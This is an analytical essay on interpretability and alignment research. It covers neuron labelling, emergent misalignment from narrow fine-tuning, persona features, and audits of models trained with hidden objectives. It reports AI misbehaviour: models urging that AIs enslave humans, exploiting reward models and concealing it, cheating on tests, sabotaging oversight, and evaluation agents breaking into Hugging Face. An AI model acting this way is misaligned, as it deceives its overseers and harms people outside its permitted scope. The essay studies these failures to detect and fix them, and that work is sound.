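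Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, tested the neurons in another way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

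This supports Cammarata's view that polysemanticity often depends on the observer. But the 1 percent is not the share of polysemantic neurons. A neuron that contributes two unrelated concepts in different contexts would pass this test, because it never contributes both at once.

Automated scores can also be high when a network has learned nothing. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that the usual scores often did not distinguish the resulting features from those of trained networks. This is probably because the text itself has structure. A random network still turns the word "blue" into the same numbers every time, so a feature that responds to "blue" is easy to label, even though the network does nothing useful with it. A good label may therefore describe the text but reveal little about the network's computation.

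This result concerns features from sparse autoencoders, so it does not directly undermine the figures for neurons. But it suggests checking any such figure against an untrained network. If investigators applied Cammarata's standard to an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B and judged that half of its poles had one main job, the 90 percent would be much less informative. Tigges and colleagues ran a related check by comparing their neurons with random directions in the same model, but that model was trained. Their ablation test is also safer than a score based on labels alone, because an untrained network has no performance to lose or recover.

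### From readable neurons to explained behaviours

Suppose that 90 percent of a network's parts really are understood, and that a behaviour depends on 20 of them. If each part has the same chance of being among the understood ones, independently of the others, the chance that an analyst understands all 20 is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

An analyst would understand all 20 parts of only about one behaviour in eight. On average, they would still understand 18 of the 20, which may be enough to explain roughly how a behaviour works but isn't enough to rule a behaviour out.

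Real behaviours may use many more parts. The circuit Arora and colleagues found for choosing between singular and plural verbs has about 200 neurons.

| Share of parts understood | Chance that all 20 are understood | Chance that all 200 are understood |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Less than one in a billion |
| 97% | 54% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

The last few percent are therefore worth much more than the first ninety to anyone who needs a complete account.

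Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose each behaviour in a network has its own 20 neurons, and 10 percent of all the neurons are unexplained. If the unexplained neurons all belonged to the same tenth of behaviours, the other 90 percent would be fully covered. If they were spread evenly, two to each behaviour, none would be. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to that in Qwen3-32B.

Cammarata expects the gaps to close faster than this arithmetic suggests, because he thinks each explained neuron makes others easier to explain. He compares a network to a jigsaw or a crossword, in which every solved piece limits what the neighbouring pieces can be. An analyst who knows what feeds an unexplained neuron and what uses its output can narrow down what the neuron does. Larger models also help, because their neurons are more specialised and easier to recognise. He suggests that understanding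 a whole network may be easier than extracting one vague concept from it, such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts that nobody has named. He adds that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels that claim highly speculative.

Errors could also compound, as in a crossword, where a wrong answer that fits its neighbours makes the next wrong answer more likely. The competing accounts of the small group networks each fitted the weights and many of the experiments, but much of their description of the whole circuit was wrong.

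Nanda's main objection is also about completeness. He told Hindustan Times that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. People could label both neurons correctly and still not know what the network does with the combination. IBTimes UK reports that he considers the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

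Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90 percent because the two figures measure different things. Someone can know the main function of nine neurons in ten and still know very little about how billions of connections combine them. In the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch and says it does not make the underlying problems any easier.

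Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with a parable instead of accepting the conclusions, though thezvi thinks he became very slightly less pessimistic. An OpenAI employee had predicted that the news was good enough to lower even Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk of doom. Another commenter, Evžen Wybitul, observed that much of the excitement came from people at OpenAI who do not work on interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, were calling the essay "fine". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

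Some practical results do not depend on who is right about the percentages. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their descriptions, their strongest examples and their effects on the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adjusting individual neurons changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor look for hidden behaviours.

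The most useful finding was about "unlearning", which means training a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and individual neurons helped show how. A developer who tested only the model's answers could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

### Hours, tools or a new idea

Extra hours did not produce the new reading of the cat and car neuron. Head Topics reports that Cammarata, who had studied the model for thousands of hours, told MIT Technology Review he saw the V shape in about five seconds. The images had been available all along, but he had not suspected that the two objects might have something in common. His experience probably helped him recognise that the shape mattered and check it against a hundred similar neurons, but there is no obvious reason why several more years of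 the same work would have led him to it.

Architectural improvements made the last layer of InceptionV1 readable. Researchers had developed them to make networks learn better, so the gain in interpretability was a side effect, though it is the kind of gain that method research aims for. This suggests that some of the labour spent on the original network went into explaining defects that later networks do not have.

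GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent must come from better tools, more careful investigation or a more lenient standard. The published figures do not show how much each contributed. Researchers could find out by having a current model explain the same 500 neurons and scoring the explanations exactly as OpenAI did in 2023. If the share with good scores rose to anything like 70 percent, the improvement would be real. If it stayed near 2 percent, most of the rise would come from the more lenient standard.

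Extra hours of work achieve more once the tools and ideas work. A model with two million neurons has four million poles. At ten minutes each, labelling them would take about 333 person-years. A large company could pay for that, but AI agents can do it much sooner. If 2 to 4 percent of the poles could not be explained, as in Qwen3-32B, between 80,000 and 160,000 would remain. The current tools would already have failed on these, so assigning more agents with the same tools would probably explain fewer poles per hour than before.

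## Emergent misalignment: explained afterwards, not foreseen

Labels for neurons would be most useful if developers could use them to predict what a model will do. A premise of the argument against more manpower is that developers mostly can't make such predictions, and emergent misalignment is the best-documented example of this failure. Researchers trained a model to do one narrow bad thing, and it started doing many unrelated bad things as well. Within four months other researchers had a plausible explanation, but hardly anyone had expected the result.

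### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment, which they first released in February 2025, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, by training it further on 6,000 requests for ordinary code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. One answer copied a file as requested but let anyone on the computer alter the copy. After this training the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as the researchers expected.

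They then asked it questions unrelated to code. When a user complained of boredom, the model suggested searching the medicine cabinet for expired pills that might make them woozy. When a user asked what it thought about AI, it answered that AIs should enslave humans. An unmodified GPT-4o scored each answer for harm, and the researchers filtered out incoherent answers.

| Model | Additional training | Questions | Misaligned answers |
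|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | Eight selected questions | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | Eight selected questions | About 20% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | Wider set, fixed in advance | About 6% |
| GPT-4o | Secure code | Open-ended questions | 1–2% at most |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | Eight selected questions | About 50% |

Owain Evans, who supervised the research, gave the 6 percent figure in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025). It is probably the fairer summary for GPT-4o, because the researchers chose the eight questions partly for the bad answers they drew. Evans also points out that even a thoroughly malicious model shouldn't be expected to score 100 percent, since it could answer most of these questions without revealing its malice. Weaker models showed almost no misalignment after the same training.

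The controls narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code, with almost the same requests, had little or no effect. Training on the same insecure answers also had little or no effect when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the answers matters, not only the code. Models they trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned either. The amount of data also mattered. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, 500 different examples produced little misalignment.

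The researchers also produced much the same misalignment without code, by training GPT-4o on sequences of numbers written by a model that had been told to be evil. The effect was strongest when a question had the same format as the training data.

### Fifty questions would have been enough

The discovery was an accident. Evans told AXRP that his team had been studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. When they asked the model trained on insecure code to rate its own alignment from 0 to 100, it gave itself a low score. To check whether this was true, Jan Betley asked the model some open-ended questions. Evans suspected at first that the fine-tuning had simply broken the model.

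Before publishing, the team surveyed AI safety researchers. According to The Decoder, respondents rated how surprising they would find various experimental results, and found the real ones highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans. The respondents did not know which results were real, which reduces hindsight bias. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls it "a little survey" and says he knows of no theory that had predicted the effect. Neither source gives the number of respondents. They relied on intuition, so the survey doesn't show whether someone who had studied the model's activations would have predicted the results better.

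Finding the effect would have taken very little work. At a rate of 6 percent, the chance that fifty independent answers would all be harmless is

$$0.94^{50} \approx 0.045$$

Fifty answers would therefore have revealed the problem about 95 percent of the time, and one person could read them in an hour. But a developer who had fine-tuned a model on code would naturally test its code. Thousands of extra testers would also have missed the effect if they had all done the same.

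### A character from the training data

In June 2025, nine researchers at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). This is Miles Wang, not the Wang who studied the Mary and John sentences. The researchers first reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning.

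1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of the model.
2. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.
3. They took about 1,000 features from the top of the ranking and steered the model with each one. Steering means adding a feature's pattern to the activations while the model runs:

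$$h' = h + s\,\phi$$

The number $s$ sets the strength, and a negative value weakens the feature.

4. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, and read the texts that activated each of them.

The most powerful feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is much better evidence than a label would be, because the researchers could cause and reduce the behaviour.

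They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers rewards any change that makes such answers more likely, including strengthening an existing bad character. That character's other habits then appear in unrelated conversations. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, produced text about adopting a "bad boy persona".

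In the same month, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues published a much simpler version that other researchers could study cheaply. They trained small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Wang and colleagues report that a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while staying coherent 99 percent of the time, and that the effect appeared in models as small as half a billion weights. Turner's team could even produce it with a "rank-1 adapter", which leaves the original weights $W$ alone and adds one very simple correction:

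$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}$$

The correction measures how much of the pattern $a$ is present in the input and adds the pattern $b$ in proportion. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, this requires training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Soligo and colleagues found that training models on different kinds of bad advice shifted their activations in similar directions, and that removing the direction found in one model from another model's activations could suppress the second model's misalignment.

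All this happened quickly because earlier research had already produced the tools. Wang and colleagues say the sparse autoencoder gave them hypotheses to test straight away and let them make faster progress than simpler methods did. It also helped that they already knew which behaviour they were trying to explain.

### Using the explanation to predict

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the toxic persona feature could serve as an early warning. They mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, but the model's answers to the usual questions showed no misalignment until 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. In another experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored zero on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active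 than before. Other tests showed that this model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

The feature therefore gave correct warnings that the standard test missed. But the researchers had chosen it because it controlled a behaviour they already knew about. They then repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. At ten minutes a feature, a careful analyst with these tools could have read all 100 in about 17 hours, and might have seen the warning before anyone discovered emergent misalignment. The analyst would still have had to guess which of the 100 mattered. The researchers confirmed their choice by steering, and they did not know how to do that without a known misbehaviour to measure. Teams searching for an objective that someone has planted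 in a model face the same harder problem of not knowing which misbehaviour to measure.

The idea of a persona also helped Evans's team invent a new case. To test whether a model could become misaligned without any bad examples in its training data, they wrote 90 harmless biographical answers, about favourite music and the like, that together fitted Adolf Hitler, and trained a model on them. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Evans for 80,000 Hours, the model then identified itself as Hitler and gave his views on politics, a subject the training data had carefully avoided. An explanation that leads researchers to a surprising new case is much more useful than one that only fits the old one. However, the team made this prediction by thinking about characters and didn't need access to the weights.

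Other cases still came as a surprise. AI companies train "helpful-only" models to answer every request so that they can measure what a model could do without safeguards. Wang and colleagues reported that a helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes suggested suicide to users unprompted, and called this a likely case of the same kind of generalisation. A year later, in mid-2026, Evans told 80,000 Hours that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models had turned out to be somewhat misaligned, which Anthropic had not intended. Evidently, people had not expected the problem in other models despite the earlier report.

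In 2026, researchers started predicting the effect from the original model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recorded that model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far each test prompt was from the centre of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to test prompts closer to the centre. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset (−1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

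The −0.73 probably overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from the network's best-performing layer. More importantly, the distance indicates where misalignment will appear but not whether it will. The secure-code control used almost the same prompts as the insecure-code experiment, so both datasets would have almost the same centre and give almost the same distances, even though only the insecure code made the model misaligned.

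Researchers also still disagree about the mechanism. Li and colleagues compared the directions that Soligo's team had considered shared, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In one model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice scored 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code, the dataset that started this research, scored −0.04. Removing a direction had reduced misalignment for several kinds of bad advice, but when Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, misalignment rose.

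They also reject the persona account, because telling a model to play an evil character did not produce the same pattern of distances. That result counts against a complete change of character, but it seems to count less against Evans's version, in which the helpful character remains and others sometimes take over.

Two other studies support the persona explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. By steering aligned models with these features, they could make them misaligned up to 62 percent of the time. They traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted its persona patterns before training any misaligned model, to show that the patterns were a cause of misalignment and not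 just a description of the result.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. A few good examples seemed to cure its misaligned models almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. This is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's similar finding that 120 examples of secure code were enough to restore alignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that even models that share a direction may not use the same components to produce the behaviour.

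### Why a million clean tests are not enough

Developers have also been surprised outside fine-tuning experiments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Despite its large staff and full access to its own models, OpenAI took about a week after the attack to conclude that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, then reconstructed the agents' actions from the records they left. OpenAI failed to foresee the attack, but this doesn't show that anyone had tried interpretability and failed. That would require someone to have analysed the models beforehand and wrongly concluded that they would not do this.

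Developers could hire more people to read outputs before releasing a model, but this gives weak guarantees about rare behaviour. Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of uses. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a clean result satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

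because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With a million clean tests, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is three in a million. That would allow about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't distinguish zero from 3,000.

Reading a million answers at a minute each takes about eight person-years. Reducing the bound to three failures in a billion uses takes a billion clean tests, which is more than 8,000 person-years of reading. AI judges can read much faster, but they make mistakes. If a judge misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$. Scores from Li's AI judge correlated with human scores at only about 0.6, although that judge was grading degrees of harm and not just spotting failures.

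The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Evans's team trained a model on normal recipes, except that those with fish or seafood also included something poisonous. According to Qureshi, the model then generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

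Suppose one prompt in 10,000 mentions the sea and the model fails on a fifth of those. A billion uses would then produce 20,000 failures. If the tests matched real use, about 100 of a million test prompts would mention the sea and about 20 would fail, so the developers would find the problem. If none of the test prompts mentioned the sea, the model could pass all million, and the calculated upper limit of 3,000 failures would be far too low. Testing another million prompts of the same kind would lower the calculated limit without reducing the number of real failures.

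Methods that read activations instead of outputs have a similar limitation, because a feature that responds only to the sea stays inactive on other subjects. Evans thinks tools that describe activations in English may detect a hidden behaviour once something has triggered it, but he is less optimistic that they can find the trigger.

### Learning from failures

An explanation that comes after a failure can still show understanding, and most engineering fields learned to predict failures by explaining earlier ones. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart in a moderate wind, a few months after it opened. Engineers studied the collapse and began testing models of new suspension bridges in wind tunnels.

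Emergent misalignment has followed this path to some extent. Developers now know to ask open-ended questions after narrow fine-tuning, and they can monitor features linked to bad characters. Both checks take little effort and might have caught the original problem. The reply also supports research into new methods more than it supports adding analyst hours, since bridge engineers needed a new kind of test and a theory of how wind acts on a deck rather than more inspectors.

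The bridge engineers' theory also applied to bridges nobody had built yet. The explanations of emergent misalignment extend only partly to new cases. They led Evans's team to the Hitler experiment and gave OpenAI its early warning, but researchers still disagree about which internal patterns carry over from one dataset to another. It is also unclear how often the standard evaluation is right. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that it overestimates the effect by counting answers that do not show broad misalignment.

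Researchers could settle much of this by publishing their predictions before they train. For each of several new datasets, they would predict whether the model will become misaligned, how often it will give misaligned answers, and on which prompts. The datasets should include pairs like secure and insecure code, where the prompts are the same and only the answers differ.

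## Audits: human teams and AI agents looking for a hidden objective

Emergent misalignment went unnoticed because nobody knew what to look for. In an audit game, the organisers train a model to have a secret aim and ask people who know nothing about the training to find it. Because the organisers know the aim, they can see what more time, wider access or better tools achieve.

### A model that exploited its grader

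In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a puzzle of this kind. The secret concerned reward models, networks that score another model's answers during training as a cheap substitute for human raters. A reward model can give higher scores for features that people don't value, and a model that has information about those features can exploit them to raise its scores.

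*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers created this aim in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model first read documents about an invented Oxford paper listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that include chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The organisers then trained the model to act on 47 of the 52 and to conceal that it was doing so.

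To win, an auditor has to discover that the model is exploiting the known errors of reward models. The chocolate is only a symptom of this, so noticing it isn't enough.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. But four results can't separate the effects of time, skill and access, and the same people can't repeat the audit once they know the answer. The paper also mentions an auditing game that Jordan Taylor and others ran with models that deliberately did badly on tests. Access did matter there, since auditors could not identify those models without looking inside them.

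### The same puzzle for AI agents

AI agents can repeat an audit as often as the organisers like, because each run starts without memory of the last. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the audit to an agent that could chat with the model, search data and use interpretability tools. According to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, the agent found the root cause in 10 to 13 percent of runs, and in 42 percent when the researchers combined findings from several investigations.

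Repetition alone could produce a gain of this size. If runs are independent and each has a 13 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 43 percent for four runs and 75 percent for ten. Repeating real runs probably helps less, because copies of one agent tend to look in the same places.

The agents' success also depended on the data used to train their sparse autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Bricken's agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on data that lacked those documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an indirect way to search for text that revealed the hidden objective.

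When Fraser-Taliente's team repeated the game with a newer agent, the agent did better when it could search only the text from the first stage of training than when it could search the text from every stage. With only the first stage to search, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The same documents were available when it could search every stage, but it mostly looked through the later stages, where it expected misbehaviour to originate.

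### Eleven thousand investigations

Comparing tools takes more than one puzzle, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using one of two methods for each.

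The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 word-pieces, then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a grading model judged any of the ten correct. The researchers did 16 runs for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
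| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, with a helper writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Auditor supplies the first words of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was a second AI system that wrote a varied batch of prompts, ran them all and returned the results. Without it, the three best techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

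The model's training mattered as much as the tools. Across all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. They succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or alter activations raised success on the easiest group from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training.

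On one of the easier models, which is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one run out of 16 using ordinary chat. At that rate, an auditor would need 47 runs for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. With an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in English, the agent succeeded in 14 runs out of 16, so two runs would give a 98 percent chance. The estimate of 47 is rough because it rests on a single success, but the difference between the two tools is large. The 47 runs would also produce 470 guesses, and an auditor without the answer key would have to work out which were right.

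Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

- Agents often don't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.
- Noisy results distract them. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads.
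- They fail to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents went on asking general questions about coding.

The researchers did not give people the same tools, so the benchmark can't show whether people would have used them better. The human teams' three wins out of four are not comparable to the first agent's 10 to 13 percent, because a team's result comes from a whole investigation and an agent's from one automated run. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

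AuditBench gives researchers a score to improve, which is roughly what Marks (2025) called for in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that great science comes from new concepts, which can't be compared numerically with the old ones. I think both are partly right. AuditBench can rank existing tools, and it showed that several of them were not working, but researchers still have to invent new ones.

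### Descriptions of activations in plain English

Two recent tools produce sentences about a network's activations, so an auditor doesn't have to interpret a list of features.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Training one requires examples with known answers. A researcher might tell a model to discuss quantum mechanics, record its activations, and train the oracle to identify the subject from those activations alone. The oracle then has to generalise to questions whose answers nobody knows.

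Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10 percent in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. When one was asked about a request for ways to bypass electronic locks, it gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The oracles' training was deliberately simple, which probably made both problems worse.

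The natural language autoencoder, which the researchers invented, doesn't require known answers. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study.

1. The verbalizer $V$ receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor $R$ receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the error

$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

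A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. The formula doesn't require the description to be readable, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers avoided this by first training the verbalizer on summaries written by another Claude model. They later checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

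With this tool, agents could solve the reward-model puzzle without seeing any training data, which they could not do reliably with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found one that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on similar general data had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not one for the concept that connected it to the other quirks.

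Earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network, and the researchers used this hint to choose where to train the tool. When they trained it two thirds of the way through, its output mentioned individual quirks but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train the tool at several.

The tool has also helped researchers investigate a problem that nobody had planted, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

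However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the tool's descriptions make false claims about the text at "a substantial rate", which stays about the same throughout training. The descriptions are more reliable about themes than about details. One description, from a text about Korean historical records, correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

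These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Claims about what the model believes can't be checked this way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one kind of belief, the model's suspicion that it was being tested, by changing how much a situation looked like a test. The tool reported more suspicion when the situation looked more like a test, even when the model never mentioned it in its answers. They conclude that the tool can compare situations but can't measure how strongly the model believes something. In one blackmail scenario, the tool detected less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 word-pieces from each long answer.

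### Planted objectives may be easy to find

Objectives planted by researchers may be unusually conspicuous. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, including spreading false facts about baking and giving bad medical advice. They ran each model and its original version on the same random web text and subtracted the activations:

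$$\delta = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}$$

The average difference reflected the fine-tuning, even though the text had nothing to do with it. When the researchers translated the difference into words, they got "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for a model trained to love cats. Adding the difference to a model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

They then asked an agent running on GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained to do. A grading model scored its answers from 1 to 5. A score of 2 meant the agent had the general idea, and a 4 or 5 required specific details.

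| What the agent received | Models scoring at least 2 | Models scoring at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

In the clearest comparison I know of between tools and effort in an audit, an agent that had the tool and asked no questions did much better than one that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the tool.

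The same result casts doubt on audits of planted objectives in general. Minder and colleagues think the traces appear because every training example concerns the same subject, so the model learns to represent that subject whatever the input. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged a score above 2. The kind of broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left few traces or none. An objective that arose during ordinary training might therefore be much harder to find. AuditBench's models are also narrow fine-tunes, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make them easier to audit.

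Audit results also depend on whether a model conceals its objective. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an automated agent worked together to examine five models. They identified the three that would sabotage Anthropic and cleared the two harmless ones, but the organisers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

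Audits have done worse on misbehaviour that nobody planted. After several cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking task with no permitted solution.

### Automated researchers

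Cheap labour can achieve more when a computer can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to fix known faults rather than find unknown ones. They chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, excessive agreement with users and invented facts. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, try it on a small model for about half an hour, and share the score with the others.

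The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{old score}}$$

If a model gave honest answers in 60 percent of cases before training and 90 percent afterwards, the method closed 75 percent of the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across several tests. The mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement.

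They found a method that worked for all ten faults. The methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

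The comparison favours the agents because only they could see a result and try again. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check that the model's other abilities were intact. The humans might have fixed some of these faults if they could have revised their ideas.

The agents also reported the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and the unseen tests partly guard against it.

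Even so, an agent costs far less per hour than a researcher, about $4 compared with $150. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, plus the computing power for training, while one researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200.

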